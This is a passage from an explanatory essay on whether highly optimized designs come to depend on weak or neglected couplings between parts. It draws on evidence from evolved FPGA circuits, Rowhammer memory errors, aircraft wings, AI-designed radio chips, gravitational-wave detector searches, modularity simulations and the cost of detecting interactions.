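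They found only one earlier device that had built itself a new kind of sensor, the electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed current between electrodes in a dish of iron solution, where fine metal threads grew along the paths that carried the most current and dissolved elsewhere. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current. Vibration affected how the threads grew, so Pask could train a dish to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one in about half a day. Other dishes came to detect magnetism or acidity. Here too the reward specified only the behaviour, and the physics of the medium determined how the device could achieve it.

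### The revival on modern chips

Research of this kind largely stopped when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip, because experimenters need to know what each configuration bit does, and the makers of later FPGAs kept that secret. In 2015, engineers presented a reverse-engineered description of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used this description to resume the research in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*.

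They first checked how much chips of the same model differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, linking 96 cells in sequence, and loaded it onto four chips in the same room. It ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, so the fastest chip was about 6 percent faster than the slowest. A digital designer never notices this difference, because a clock slow enough for the slowest chip works for all of them.

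They then evolved an oscillator to match a chosen frequency. It reached the target within 100 generations, though its frequency wandered by up to 100 Hz. It produced no output on two of three other chips, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude and then stopped the output, which returned when the chip cooled. After being refrigerated to 7 °C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

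The same differences between chips changed a hand-made oscillator by a few percent and stopped an evolved one altogether. One would expect this if selection had favoured a state that depends on small peculiarities of one chip. But the evidence comes from a single evolved circuit, which was unsteady even on the chip where it evolved. Its task was also harder than the hand-made oscillator's, because it is more difficult to get a slow oscillation from fast cells than a quick one.

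Whitley and colleagues were still working to reproduce the tone detector. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports evolving one on an iCE40, with a setup that could reconfigure the chip at more than 130 times the rate of previous setups. Tone detectors can therefore evolve on chips other than Thompson's. A separate clamping test is needed to check whether the new hardware also shows the most famous detail of the original, the influence of cells with no wired path to the output. Whitley and colleagues confirmed the broader and less surprising result that evolved circuits depend on their device and its temperature.

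### Disturbance between rows of memory

A neglected coupling of the same general kind as those in laboratory-evolved circuits also turned up in memory chips that manufacturers had sold by the million. A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any capacitor in it. The charge leaks away, so the system refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds.

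Opening a row disturbs the rows next to it by making their capacitors leak charge faster. The effect of a single opening is negligible, but if a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring capacitor can lose so much charge that its bit changes. Engineers call this *Rowhammer*. *PuDHammer* (2025) lists voltage deviations and the injection and trapping of electrons among the physical causes of such disturbances.

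In Rowhammer, many small effects add up in the same direction but stay hidden until their total crosses a threshold and a bit flips. Refreshing resets the total, so a flip depends on the number of openings between refreshes.

Kim and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2014, found that disturbing a neighbouring row took at least 139,000 openings. Suppose that ordinary use opens rows a million times during one interval, spread evenly over a bank of 65,000 rows. Each row then opens about 15 times, roughly one nine-thousandth of the number needed. Real programs return to some addresses far more than to others, but processors keep recently used data in a separate fast memory, the cache, so most repeated accesses don't open a row. A chip could therefore run ordinary software for years without an error of this kind, and its owner would have excellent evidence from typical states that neighbouring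 rows are independent.

That evidence was a poor guide to how memory behaves under deliberately chosen patterns of access. *RowHammer* (2016), the researchers' own summary of their 2014 study, reports that 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested had such errors. The modules came from three major manufacturers and dated from 2008 to 2014. The earliest vulnerable one was from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. In the worst case, about one cell in 1,700 could flip.

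The errors matter for security because operating systems keep programs apart by giving each one its own region of memory. Two such regions can occupy neighbouring rows, so a program can change another program's data just by accessing its own memory, which it is permitted to do. In *RowHammer*, a retrospective on the discovery, Mutlu and Kim call this a prime and perhaps the first example of a circuit-level failure that led to a practical and widespread security vulnerability.

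### Chips since 2014

The coupling has become stronger as chips have improved in other respects. *JENGA* (2026) explains that smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer together, which makes them more prone to leakage and to interference from their neighbours. *Spatial Variation-Aware Read Disturbance Defenses* (2024) reports that about 1.7 percent of bits in one module flipped after about 128,000 row openings. That is nearly 30 times the highest share found in 2014, although the tests were not identical and other modules differed widely.

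Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)*, tested 212 DDR4 chips, again from all three major manufacturers. They report that errors appear after tens of thousands of openings, compared with 139,000 in the earlier study. They also measured how the strength of the coupling varies across more than 300,000 memory rows, and such data are rare for real couplings. Only a few rows are close to the weakest. In every bank they tested, about 90 percent of the rows could withstand at least 1.44 times as many openings as the weakest one.

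The number of openings that a row can withstand changes unpredictably over time, so measuring the weakest row once may not give a safe limit. Olgun and colleagues measured each row 1,000 times to study this variation. When they repeatedly tested all the rows in one module at a level that most of them could withstand, a single round missed 48 percent of the errors. A test that finds no errors therefore offers less assurance than the arithmetic of random samples would suggest, because the coupling may strengthen later.

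They also modeled a countermeasure that relies on one such measurement, combined with an error-correcting code that repairs single flipped bits. The model predicts an error that the code cannot repair once every 1.6 to 12 years, depending on the module. Checking every row about every 65 hours, and adding a very large safety margin for any row that has already failed, raises the worst case from 1.6 years to about 2,100 years. The remedy allows some errors and repairs them, because nobody can guarantee that the limit is right.

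*Retrospective* (2023) notes that manufacturers have also responded by changing both the chips and the controllers that manage them. According to *ScaleDisturb* (2026), the current DDR5 standard includes a counter for every row. When the count reaches a set fraction of the danger level, the chip signals the controller, which must then issue a command to manage the refresh. The standard thus accounts for a coupling that earlier designs neglected.

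Such a counter deals with the coupling its designers had in mind, but researchers have since found others. Keeping a row open for a long time also disturbs its neighbours, and *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (2026) points out that this takes far fewer openings. The danger level also depends on the stored data, the access pattern, the module, the row and the time. A limit that is safe for one kind of disturbance may be too high for another. The counters also create a new coupling, because the extra refreshes take time. *JENGA* is about how someone could use them to disrupt the predictable timing that real-time systems need.

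Rowhammer carries over from one device to another better than the evolved circuits did. The tone detector and the oscillators relied on accidents of a particular chip, and they performed worse when the experimenters moved them. Rowhammer results from the way all manufacturers pack memory cells, so one can expect to find it in a chip that nobody has tested. The details vary from module to module, but Mutlu and Kim note that the errors occur at consistently predictable places. Relying on accidental couplings can make a system fragile, but this is largely not a problem when a whole class of devices shares the couplings.

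People found Rowhammer by reasoning about the physics and then testing, which is closer to model-based search than to blind selection. They did not need a complete model, and the theory of why these errors happen was still unsettled more than a decade after researchers learned to produce them at will. In *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance*, Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2025) compared tests of 96 chips with the leading simulations of the underlying physics and found that they disagreed. They suspect either that the usual methods for working out a chip's internal layout are unreliable on modern chips, or that the simulations omit a major cause.

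## Whether highly optimized designs depend more on interactions between their parts

If strong optimization tends to find states that rely on neglected couplings, designs near the limits of what is possible should get more of their performance from interactions between their parts than ordinary designs do. Engineering and biology offer many designs to compare. The best test is to switch off one interaction in a finished design and measure how much performance drops, as Thompson did by clamping cells in the evolved tone detector. Many studies only count connections, but a design can have many connections that add nothing to its performance.

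### Products with little weight or space to spare

Engineers call a product *modular* if they can design, test and replace its parts separately, and *integral* if they can't. Whitney (2002) argued in *Physical Limits to Modularity* that machines carrying a lot of power will never be as modular as digital chips. Whitney's sponsors at DARPA, the American defence research agency, had wanted the designers of devices such as missile seekers to copy chip design methods. These methods were attractive because, by Whitney's figures, about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts into full production in three years, while an aircraft with as many parts might take 5,000 people five years.

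Whitney traces the difference to power. A logic gate draws almost no power from the gate before it, so it behaves the same in a system as it does alone. Its voltage thresholds also stop small disturbances from spreading. But a turbine and a propeller load each other, so engineers have to design them together. In machines, side effects such as vibration and heat can also carry about as much power as the main function.

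Mechanical parts also do several jobs at once. The housing of a car's automatic transmission carries the drive load, holds the fluid, reduces noise and keeps the gears and shafts in position. If each job had a separate part, the transmission would be too big, be too heavy or waste too much energy. Whitney concludes that modular design does not work under severe limits on weight, space or energy.

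This is the direction the argument predicts, but most of these couplings are strong, and no competent engineer neglects them. Whitney's remarks on chips are more relevant. The more tightly designers pack components, the more likely they are to need to check the whole system for misbehaviour that no component shows alone. For example, memory rows began to disturb one another as cells shrank. In later lecture slides, Whitney (2011) refers to "undeclared interfaces" and to behaviour that engineers cannot easily trace to particular modules, and concludes that all real systems are integral to some degree.

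Hölttä-Otto and de Weck (2007), in *Degree of modularity in engineering systems and products*, found that real products under tight technical constraints, such as limits on weight or size, tended to be more integral, or less modular. They listed a product's components along both sides of a matrix and marked each pair that was connected. One of their measures is the share of possible entries that are marked, so a product with 10 components, 90 possible entries and 18 marks scores 0.2. Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, had earlier argued that light weight, tight packaging and low power use can all hinder full modularity.

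These counts don't establish the cause. Components in a small case may have more connections simply because they are closer together, and the matrix records whether two components connect, not how much performance would suffer if they didn't. Part of the saving may also come from leaving out the interfaces between modules, which Whitney notes take up space and add weight. *Are Modular Products Larger Than Integral Products?* (Celona, Embry-Pelrine and Hölttä-Otto, 2007) cites the claim that modular products are larger and heavier for a similar reason. A product can therefore become more integral as it gets lighter without exploiting any effect that its designers used to ignore.

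### A wing optimized in sequence and jointly

Aircraft wings show how much joint optimization can gain, because a simple case has an exact solution. Producing lift causes *induced drag*. For a given span and total lift, this drag is lowest when the lift falls off toward the tips in the shape of half an ellipse. Designers who work in sequence can choose that shape first and then make the spar, the main beam inside the wing, strong enough to carry the load. In 1933 the aerodynamicist Ludwig Prandtl considered both together, holding the total lift and the spar's weight fixed while varying the span and the lift distribution.

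Let b be the span, and let the lift at a distance (b/2)cos θ from the middle of the wing be proportional to

sin θ + r sin 3θ

Here r = 0 gives the ellipse, and a negative r moves lift toward the middle, which reduces bending. If the spar's weight is proportional to the total bending that it resists along its length, the same spar weight allows a longer wing. Relative to the elliptical wing,

span = 1/√(1 + r)

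induced drag = (1 + 3r²)(1 + r)

At r = −1/3, the lowest value possible before the tips start to push downward, the wing is 22 percent longer and has 11 percent less induced drag. At the original span, the new lift distribution would have raised induced drag by a third, so an aerodynamicist who considered only that span would reject it. It reduces drag only because it also reduces bending, which lets the structure support a longer wing.

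Induced drag makes up roughly 40 percent of an airliner's drag in cruise, so total drag would fall by 4 or 5 percent. That is valuable to an airline, but far smaller than the fivefold gain in the example with 10,000 choices in each subsystem. The coupling between lift and bending is also strong and well known, so this case is better evidence for optimizing subsystems together than for weak effects causing surprises.

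### Radio chips designed by search

Wireless chips are a harder test, because search programs have produced layouts that experts cannot explain. A human designer usually assembles one from familiar metal shapes, such as spirals and straight lines. A search program can instead divide the metal layers into a grid of pixels, fill or clear each pixel, and simulate the electromagnetic field of the whole structure for each layout. This procedure does not prevent the parts from affecting one another.

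Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton described chips of this kind in 2024. Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that the structures look random and that humans "cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) also describes the group's designs as counterintuitive and better-performing than traditional chips.

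*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes similar work by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. In one of their amplifiers, every stage looks wrong by textbook standards, but together the stages outperform conventional designs. Their power amplifiers reached more than 30 percent efficiency on fabricated chips smaller than a grain of rice.

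Stages that look bad separately but work well together are to be expected at a joint optimum. But Chenna and Hashemi both say they cannot explain why the designs work, so nobody yet knows how much of the gain comes from interactions between stages and how much from better shapes within each stage. A search with the same computing budget, but restricted to conventional stages, would help separate the two.

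Zolkov, Chenna and Hashemi (2026), in *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization*, come closer to such a comparison. They designed quadrature couplers, which use the interaction between the fields of closely spaced conductors to split a signal into two halves a quarter of a cycle apart. A conventional search adjusts a few overall dimensions, so the conductors interact in the same way along their whole length. Zolkov and colleagues used a search that let each section of a conductor lie beside the other conductor, on top of it, or partly both. This search did better than the conventional one, which stalled.

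The freer search could also vary the width of every section and the metal around it, a total of 247 settings, so the type of interaction may explain only part of the gain. It also outperformed a search over individual pixels, which can represent any structure. Allowing more interactions doesn't help if the search can't find the useful ones.

Strange layouts can also work in a fairly ordinary way. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 text drawings of eight evolved layouts and asked it to write an equivalent circuit for each and predict the response from 20 to 100 GHz. The model had no calculator or simulator. Its average error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for guessing 50 ohms at every frequency. Much of the error was a shift in frequency. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by 1.19,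 the error between 20 and 80 GHz fell from 0.28 to 0.08, though they had fitted that factor to the same eight layouts.

The model always found a circuit in which the signal passes mainly through one element after another, which is how textbooks teach engineers to think about these networks. Holes in the metal had suggested that signals might take several paths and interfere, but Zhou and Sengupta judged the holes too small for that to matter. A design that people can't understand therefore need not depend on unusual interactions, though these layouts were simple matching networks, and a complete amplifier with several stages may well behave differently.

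The clearest case of a neglected coupling in this kind of engineering comes from metasurfaces, flat sheets of tiny structures that shape light or radio waves. Designers often choose each structure as if it acted alone. *Homeostatic neuro-metasurfaces for dynamic wireless channel management* criticizes this approach for neglecting the couplings between neighbours. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Metasurfaces Spanning Multidimensional Light Field Control and Free Space Computing*, a review, describes how An and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a structure's behaviour from its own shape and the shapes of its neighbours. Designs that accounted for the neighbours diffracted light significantly more efficiently. The gain may have come from using the coupling to do something new, which is the kind of dependence the argument predicts, or only from correcting an error that the coupling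 used to cause.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for new detector designs. They also switched off particular interactions and measured the difference, a test that most chip studies lack. Existing detectors such as LIGO use laser light to compare the lengths of two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long. The study simulated grids of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that can represent a huge variety of layouts, depending on their settings, of which the smallest grid has up to 187. A program called Urania searched these grids for about 1.5 million processor-hours.

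Krenn and colleagues compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO. To be fair to the human design, they first re-tuned more than 50 of its settings for each task. Urania found 50 designs that beat the re-tuned version. For the best design in each frequency range, the largest gains in sensitivity were:

| Signals sought | Frequency range | Gain over re-tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
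|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 | 9.0 |

These are peak values. Averaged over the range, the supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive as the re-tuned Voyager, and the design for neutron-star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive. Re-tuning the human-designed layout seems to account for much of the improvement at the lowest frequencies, and the rest must come from new layouts.

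The supernova design relies heavily on *radiation pressure*, the tiny push that light gives a mirror. In a conventional detector this push adds noise, and heavier mirrors reduce that noise. Urania could set mirror masses from 10 grams to 200 kilograms, and for one cavity in this design it set them to 10 grams, which makes the effect as strong as possible. Krenn and colleagues also simulated the design with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light could not move. The comparison showed that radiation pressure amplifies the signal about a thousandfold but the quantum noise only a little.

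The broadband design gets a smaller benefit from a weaker link. A filter cavity sends a small part of its light back into the main instrument. Considering only quantum noise, this makes the detector 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 Hz as it would be with the cavity sealed off.

Both results support the prediction, because the gain disappears when the interaction is removed. But physicists already knew about radiation pressure and had used it to amplify signals in the standard layout, and the simulator included it. Urania found a better use for this coupling. Like any search inside a simulation, it could not have discovered a coupling that the simulator left out.

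Effects that Krenn and colleagues left out of the main search could still spoil a design. The search had allowed cavities as short as 10 centimetres, and when the team calculated the thermal noise of the simplified designs, it was far too high in those with short cavities and light mirrors. They had to optimize again with a minimum cavity length of 5 metres. When they tested a design at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania tended to exploit this by placing very narrow resonances exactly at those frequencies. In both cases, a simplification that would have been harmless for an ordinary design failed for an optimized one.

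*Generative Optical Design*, an account by Adhikari's Caltech Experimental Gravity group, is more optimistic and states that the simplified designs have no more thermal noise than Voyager. It also says that ground vibration and the suspension and alignment of the mirrors have yet to be included, and that these effects may change which layouts are best. Some beam splitters would have to match their intended reflectivity to about 0.1 percent, while other settings could be off by 10 percent with little effect.

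A stronger optimizer can produce a simpler detector. *ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni et al., 2026) used AI agents to improve both the starting point and the procedure of such searches. On eight new layouts, its system reached an average loss of 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best standard method (lower is better). In the detector the paper examined most closely, the standard method Adam kept the original structure and reached a loss of 0.666. The stronger search reduced the contribution of three optical branches almost to zero and reached 0.155.

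Krenn and colleagues likewise found that automatic simplification removed most of the lasers in Urania's designs with little loss of sensitivity. Most possible interactions in a detector apparently add nothing, and strongly optimizing its sensitivity uses a few of them intensively and discards many others. Researchers who only counted connections could therefore conclude that the better detector has weaker couplings, even if the remaining ones matter more than before.

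### Simulated evolution under fixed and changing goals

Organisms have had far longer to exploit interactions between their parts, yet many biological networks are modular. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) used simulated circuits to investigate why. The circuits had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and were made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both of their inputs are 1. The first goal was to output 1 if X differed from Y and Z differed from W. The second was to output 1 if at least one of the pairs differed.

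Circuits that evolved under the first goal alone were mostly tangled, with no clear division between the two pairs of inputs. In other runs, Kashtan and Alon switched between the goals every 20 generations. The circuits in these runs evolved one module to compare X with Y, another to compare Z with W, and a few gates to combine the answers, so a switch of goals required changes only in those gates. When the goal stopped changing, the modular circuits gradually became tangled too.

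The circuits may have become tangled simply because there are more ways to be tangled than to be modular. If 10 gates form two modules of five, 50 of the 90 possible one-way links between gates run from one module to the other. Random rewiring that does no harm will therefore usually make a circuit less modular, unless something selects against it. Tangling did not allow a higher score, since a modular circuit can also answer all 16 combinations of inputs correctly. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that optimizing for one goal makes a design depend more on couplings.

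Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, applied such a pressure without changing the goal. They evolved neural networks to detect, from eight pixels, whether there was an object on the left and another on the right. They selected for performance alone in one set of runs, and for both performance and less wiring in another.

After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, compared with 0.18 for the others. The measure is the share of connections that fall inside modules, minus the share expected by chance. The network had separate modules for the left and right inputs in 56 percent of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one. The median network with a connection cost also performed the task perfectly, while the median network without one scored 0.98.

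The more entangled networks performed slightly worse, so their extra connections were not a sign of stronger optimization. The tasks in these experiments divide neatly into two halves, and a modular solution can be perfect, so the experiments are weak evidence about tasks in which interactions raise the highest possible score. They do show that counting the connections in an evolved system is a poor way to tell whether those connections are useful.

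### Which objectives favour couplings and which favour modules

Optimization can strengthen or weaken the dependence between parts, and the objective largely determines which:

| Objective | Effect on dependence between parts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High performance within severe limits on weight, space or energy | Stronger | Whitney; Hölttä-Otto and de Weck |
| Sensitivity of a detector in one frequency range | Strong use of a few couplings, others dropped | Krenn and colleagues; Feng and colleagues |
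| Several changing goals with the same subtasks | Weaker | Kashtan and Alon |
| Performance with a cost for connections | Weaker | Clune and colleagues |
| Quick design, easy upgrades and interchangeable parts | Weaker | Whitney |

A product often has to meet several of these objectives at once. Whitney expects technical and business pressures to keep pulling mechanical design in opposite directions.

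The change from one result to the other can be abrupt. In the smooth machine with two settings, x and y, the joint optimum has a value of 2/(1−c) when the coupling has strength c. If the designer can choose any c from 0 to 0.5, but each unit of coupling subtracts k from the value, the best choice at k = 3.9 is the strongest coupling allowed, which gives a net value of 2.05. At k = 4.1, the same choice would give only 1.95, so the designer does better with no coupling and a value of 2. Intermediate strengths are never best, because each extra bit of coupling adds more value than the last. The optimizer is perfect in both cases, and the small difference in k determines whether its design depends on the coupling.

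The pressure to use modules also depends partly on who or what does the designing. Engineers value separate parts because they can work on them in parallel and understand them one at a time. This matters less when a program simulates the whole layout, and Gruet reports that such programs can cut the time needed to design a radio chip from 6–12 months to two weeks or less. As whole-system design gets easier, that reason for modularity should weaken, though people will still want parts they can test, repair and replace.

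## What it costs to find and use a weak coupling

An optimizer that puts effort into understanding a neighbouring system has less left for its own task. To use a coupling, it has to model both systems and the link between them, while working within its own domain requires a model of only one. The same effort will often gain more inside the domain. A powerful optimizer may therefore stay there, as most people do, because crossing the boundary isn't worth the trouble. This is the best reply to the argument because it can be right even when better states exist across the boundary.

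### Simon's safe

Simon used a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each to illustrate how many tries a search can take. If only the complete combination has any effect, a thief will try half of the 100^10 possibilities on average, or 5 × 10^19. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all.

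Simon adds in a footnote that the safe example may exaggerate the saving, since it treats every arrangement as equally likely. His other example is a watchmaker who builds watches from stable subassemblies, so he loses little work when a customer's call interrupts him. The watchmaker example gives a saving in the thousands instead of 10^17, and Simon calls the smaller figure exceedingly conservative.

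Now suppose that two of the dials are coupled and click only when both are right. A thief who knows which two they are needs about 100²/2 = 5,000 tries for the pair and 400 for the other eight dials. In general, k coupled dials take about 100^k/2 tries:

| Dials that must be right together | Average tries for the whole safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 5,400 |
| 3 | about 500,000 |
| 4 | about 50 million |
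| 10 | 5 × 10^19 |

In this case, a thief who doesn't know which dials are coupled can find out with only about 200 more tries, by turning each dial alone. Eight dials click and the two coupled ones don't.

A neglected coupling is usually harder to notice, because everything works without it. Suppose all ten dials click on their own and the door opens after 500 tries, but the safe also has a hidden drawer that opens whenever a certain two dials are at a certain pair of settings. If a thief spins all the dials at random, each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the drawer, so the search takes 10,000 tries on average. Working through the 45 pairs of dials one after another, with 10,000 combinations each, would take about 225,000 tries on average. Random spinning is faster because each try tests one combination for every pair, and it would take no longer if the safe had 1,000 dials.

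Opening the drawer still takes 20 times as many tries as opening the door, and the thief doesn't know that the drawer exists. On a street full of defective safes, the thief could use the same 10,000 tries to open 20 more doors, but a thief who has only this one safe doesn't have that option.

### Finding out which parts interact

The number of parts that must be right together therefore matters much more than the number of parts in the system. Software testers rely on the same fact. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards institute NIST, reports that one or two input values cause most software failures. Progressively fewer failures require three or more, and all or nearly all require at most six. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, about 40 percent of one web server's failures involved a single value, another 30 percent involved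 a pair, and almost 90 percent involved three or fewer.

Testers can check such combinations with a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters appears at least once. For n parameters with v values each, NIST gives the number of tests as proportional to v^t log n. If two domains each have 1,000 parameters with ten values per parameter, covering all pairs in the combined set takes only about a tenth more tests than covering the pairs in one domain, though each test has to run both systems. Covering triples instead of pairs multiplies the number of tests by ten. Looking for couplings across a boundary can thus take fairly few extra tests if the useful ones involve few variables.

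These records include only failures that somebody noticed. A failure that needs ten conditions at once would rarely occur in ordinary use, so the records are weak evidence of how many such failures exist.

Covering arrays also work best when the effect is obvious, such as a program crash. Noise may hide a weak coupling. To measure an interaction between two variables, an experimenter changes the first variable at each of two settings of the second and compares the two effects, which takes four measurements. If each measurement has random noise with standard deviation σ, an interaction of size δ equals three standard errors after about 36(σ/δ)² repetitions of all four. That is 3,600 repetitions for an interaction a tenth as large as the noise, and 360,000 for one a hundredth as large.

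In typical states, halving a coupling quadruples the number of repetitions needed to detect it. Someone who can push the system to extremes may need far fewer. In the invented machine with a neglected term of 0.001x³, the term is 1,000 times as large at x = 10 as at x = 1, so a tester could detect it at x = 10 with a millionth as many repetitions.

Noise is less of a problem for an optimizer that works with a formula or a simulation, where the only error in a repeated calculation comes from rounding. *Incremental Recursive Ranking Grouping for Large Scale Global Optimization* (Komarnicki, Przewozniczek and colleagues, 2022) reviews ways to find out which variables interact. The basic method evaluates each pair four times, which takes up to 2n(n−1) evaluations for n variables, or about 2 million for 1,000 variables. A later method tests whole groups of variables against each other and subdivides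 only the groups that interact. The number of evaluations it needs grows as n log n, which is about 10,000 here before constant factors. The method the paper proposes takes more computation than recent competing methods, but Komarnicki and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on the total computation needed for optimization.

An interaction between variables can be real but useless for optimization. Komarnicki and colleagues give the example of minimizing (|x| + |y|)². Moving x from 1 to 2 adds 5 when y is 1 and 7 when y is 2, so the basic test detects an interaction. But the best value of x is 0 whatever y is, so an optimizer can set each variable separately. Their own method looks for cases where changing one variable reverses the ranking of two values of another. This is closer to what optimization requires, since a coupling is not worth modelling if it never changes which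 values to choose.

Sometimes a valuable interaction would be easy to find, but nobody looks for it. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, the statistician Box describes a bearing that lasted five times as long when engineers increased both the heat treatment of the inner ring and the osculation of the outer ring (how closely its groove fits the balls). Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades without finding this, probably, Box suggests, because most engineers changed one factor at a time. Engineers who work that way test the standard bearing and each change by itself, but never both changes together. For this pair, one extra test would have revealed the interaction. But 20 factors form 190 pairs, and a single success doesn't show how many of them are worth testing.

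### Simulations of modular and integrated search

Economists and management researchers have simulated the choice between searching within modules and searching the whole system. *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation* (Frenken, Marengo and Valente, 1999) used systems of 12 two-option choices, which allow 4,096 designs. Each simulated agent divided the choices into equal blocks, picked a block at random and changed one or more of the choices in it. The agent kept the new design if the whole system scored higher. Some agents treated every choice as its own block, and others treated all 12 choices as one block.

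Some of the systems consisted of three independent blocks of four choices. Agents that searched in smaller blocks improved quickly and then got stuck. Agents that searched in blocks of four also improved quickly, and all of them reached the best design. Agents that searched all 12 choices together improved slowly but steadily, and they could all reach the best design too, given enough time. If the blocks can be searched in parallel, making them one choice smaller halves the search time, so searching in blocks of four is about 256 times as fast as searching the whole system.

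Frenken and colleagues then added a few one-way links between the three blocks, which made the system nearly decomposable. Now only a search of all 12 choices was certain to find the best design. But after every ten tries, new agents replaced the 30 worst of the 180 and copied the block sizes of surviving agents. Agents with blocks of four came to dominate, and even agents with blocks of three, which cut across the real structure, did better than those that searched the whole system. The strategy that was sure to find the best design lost to faster ones, which supports the cost objection.

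In *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004) obtained similar results with 40 choices in true blocks of five. Agents that changed one choice at a time led for the first few hundred tries and then got stuck. Within 10,000 tries, every agent that searched in blocks of five had found the best of about a trillion designs, while no agent that searched in blocks of one or ten had. But when selection removed the weakest agents every 50 tries, those that changed one choice at a time had the advantage, because the others were removed before they could catch up.

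Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, give figures for how far each kind of search gets. Their systems had 30 choices in five true modules, with a few links between modules. The designers did not necessarily know this and might assume a different number. In each period, every assumed module tried one random change and kept it if the module's own score rose. The average scores over 100 runs were:

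| Modules the designers assumed | Score of the whole system after 100 periods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 5 (correct) | 0.680 |
| 30 | between 0.565 and 0.575, rising and falling |

The five-module search had levelled off by then, but the search without modules was still improving. By period 1,000 it had reached 0.685, overtaking the modular search by less than 1 percent. Ethiraj and Levinthal do not report testing whether this gap could be due to chance.

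Counting periods makes the integrated search look slower than it was, because five modules make five attempts per period and a single module makes one. The modular search had made 500 attempts by period 100, and the integrated search had made 1,000 by period 1,000. Measured in attempts, overtaking therefore took at most twice as long, not ten times as long.

The 30-module search did badly because each module judged changes only by its own score. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations, a change could help one module and harm its neighbours, which then changed in response. They conclude that designers who are unsure of the true structure should err on the side of too few modules. Frenken and colleagues instead had their agents check the whole system's score, so a wrong division into blocks could stop progress but never make a design worse. Searching within modules saves a lot of work, but it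 is safest when someone tests the results on the whole system.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also quote an account of how Intel developed its Itanium processor, with a team of as many as 500 people. Separate groups designed the modules. When the team first fitted the modules together, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Later, changes that sped up slow signals in one module forced engineers to rework others. The team had to learn about these couplings to make the chip work, whether or not it wanted to exploit any. Once engineers have learned about a coupling, they can exploit it with little further work.

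Integrated search can also perform better for reasons unrelated to couplings. Brusoni and colleagues found that it did so when scores changed rapidly, even in systems whose parts did not interact. When a change leaves a design in a bad state, a large random jump is more likely to improve it than a small one, and tends to improve it by more.

All of these simulated agents used blind selection, so including more variables meant making more random attempts. Model-based search can avoid those extra attempts, but obtaining the model takes resources too. In the example with 10,000 choices in each subsystem, an optimizer given the formula could go straight to the joint optimum, while step-by-step improvement got trapped.

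### When a coupling repays its cost

Let B be the optimizer's budget, in hours of work or any other unit, and let F be the fixed amount needed to find, model and test a coupling that adds g to the score. If the optimizer spends F on the coupling, it has only B − F left for work inside the domain. The coupling is worth using if g exceeds the gain from spending F inside the domain instead.

Suppose that in-domain gain grows as a·ln(B), so that each doubling of the budget adds the same amount. If F is small compared with B, the optimizer gives up

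a·ln(B) − a·ln(B − F) ≈ aF/B

and the coupling pays once

B > aF/g

With a = 1, F = 1,000 and g = 0.01, the threshold is about 100,000:

| Budget | In-domain gain from the full budget | In-domain gain given up | Gain from the coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

At the threshold, the coupling adds less than a thousandth of the total score. Optimizers with a budget of 10,000 correctly ignore it, and an observer watching them would see no sign that an optimizer with a budget of a million should use it.

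Returns from random search diminish even faster. If the budget is the number of random draws and the in-domain scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold for the same coupling is only about 24,000 draws.

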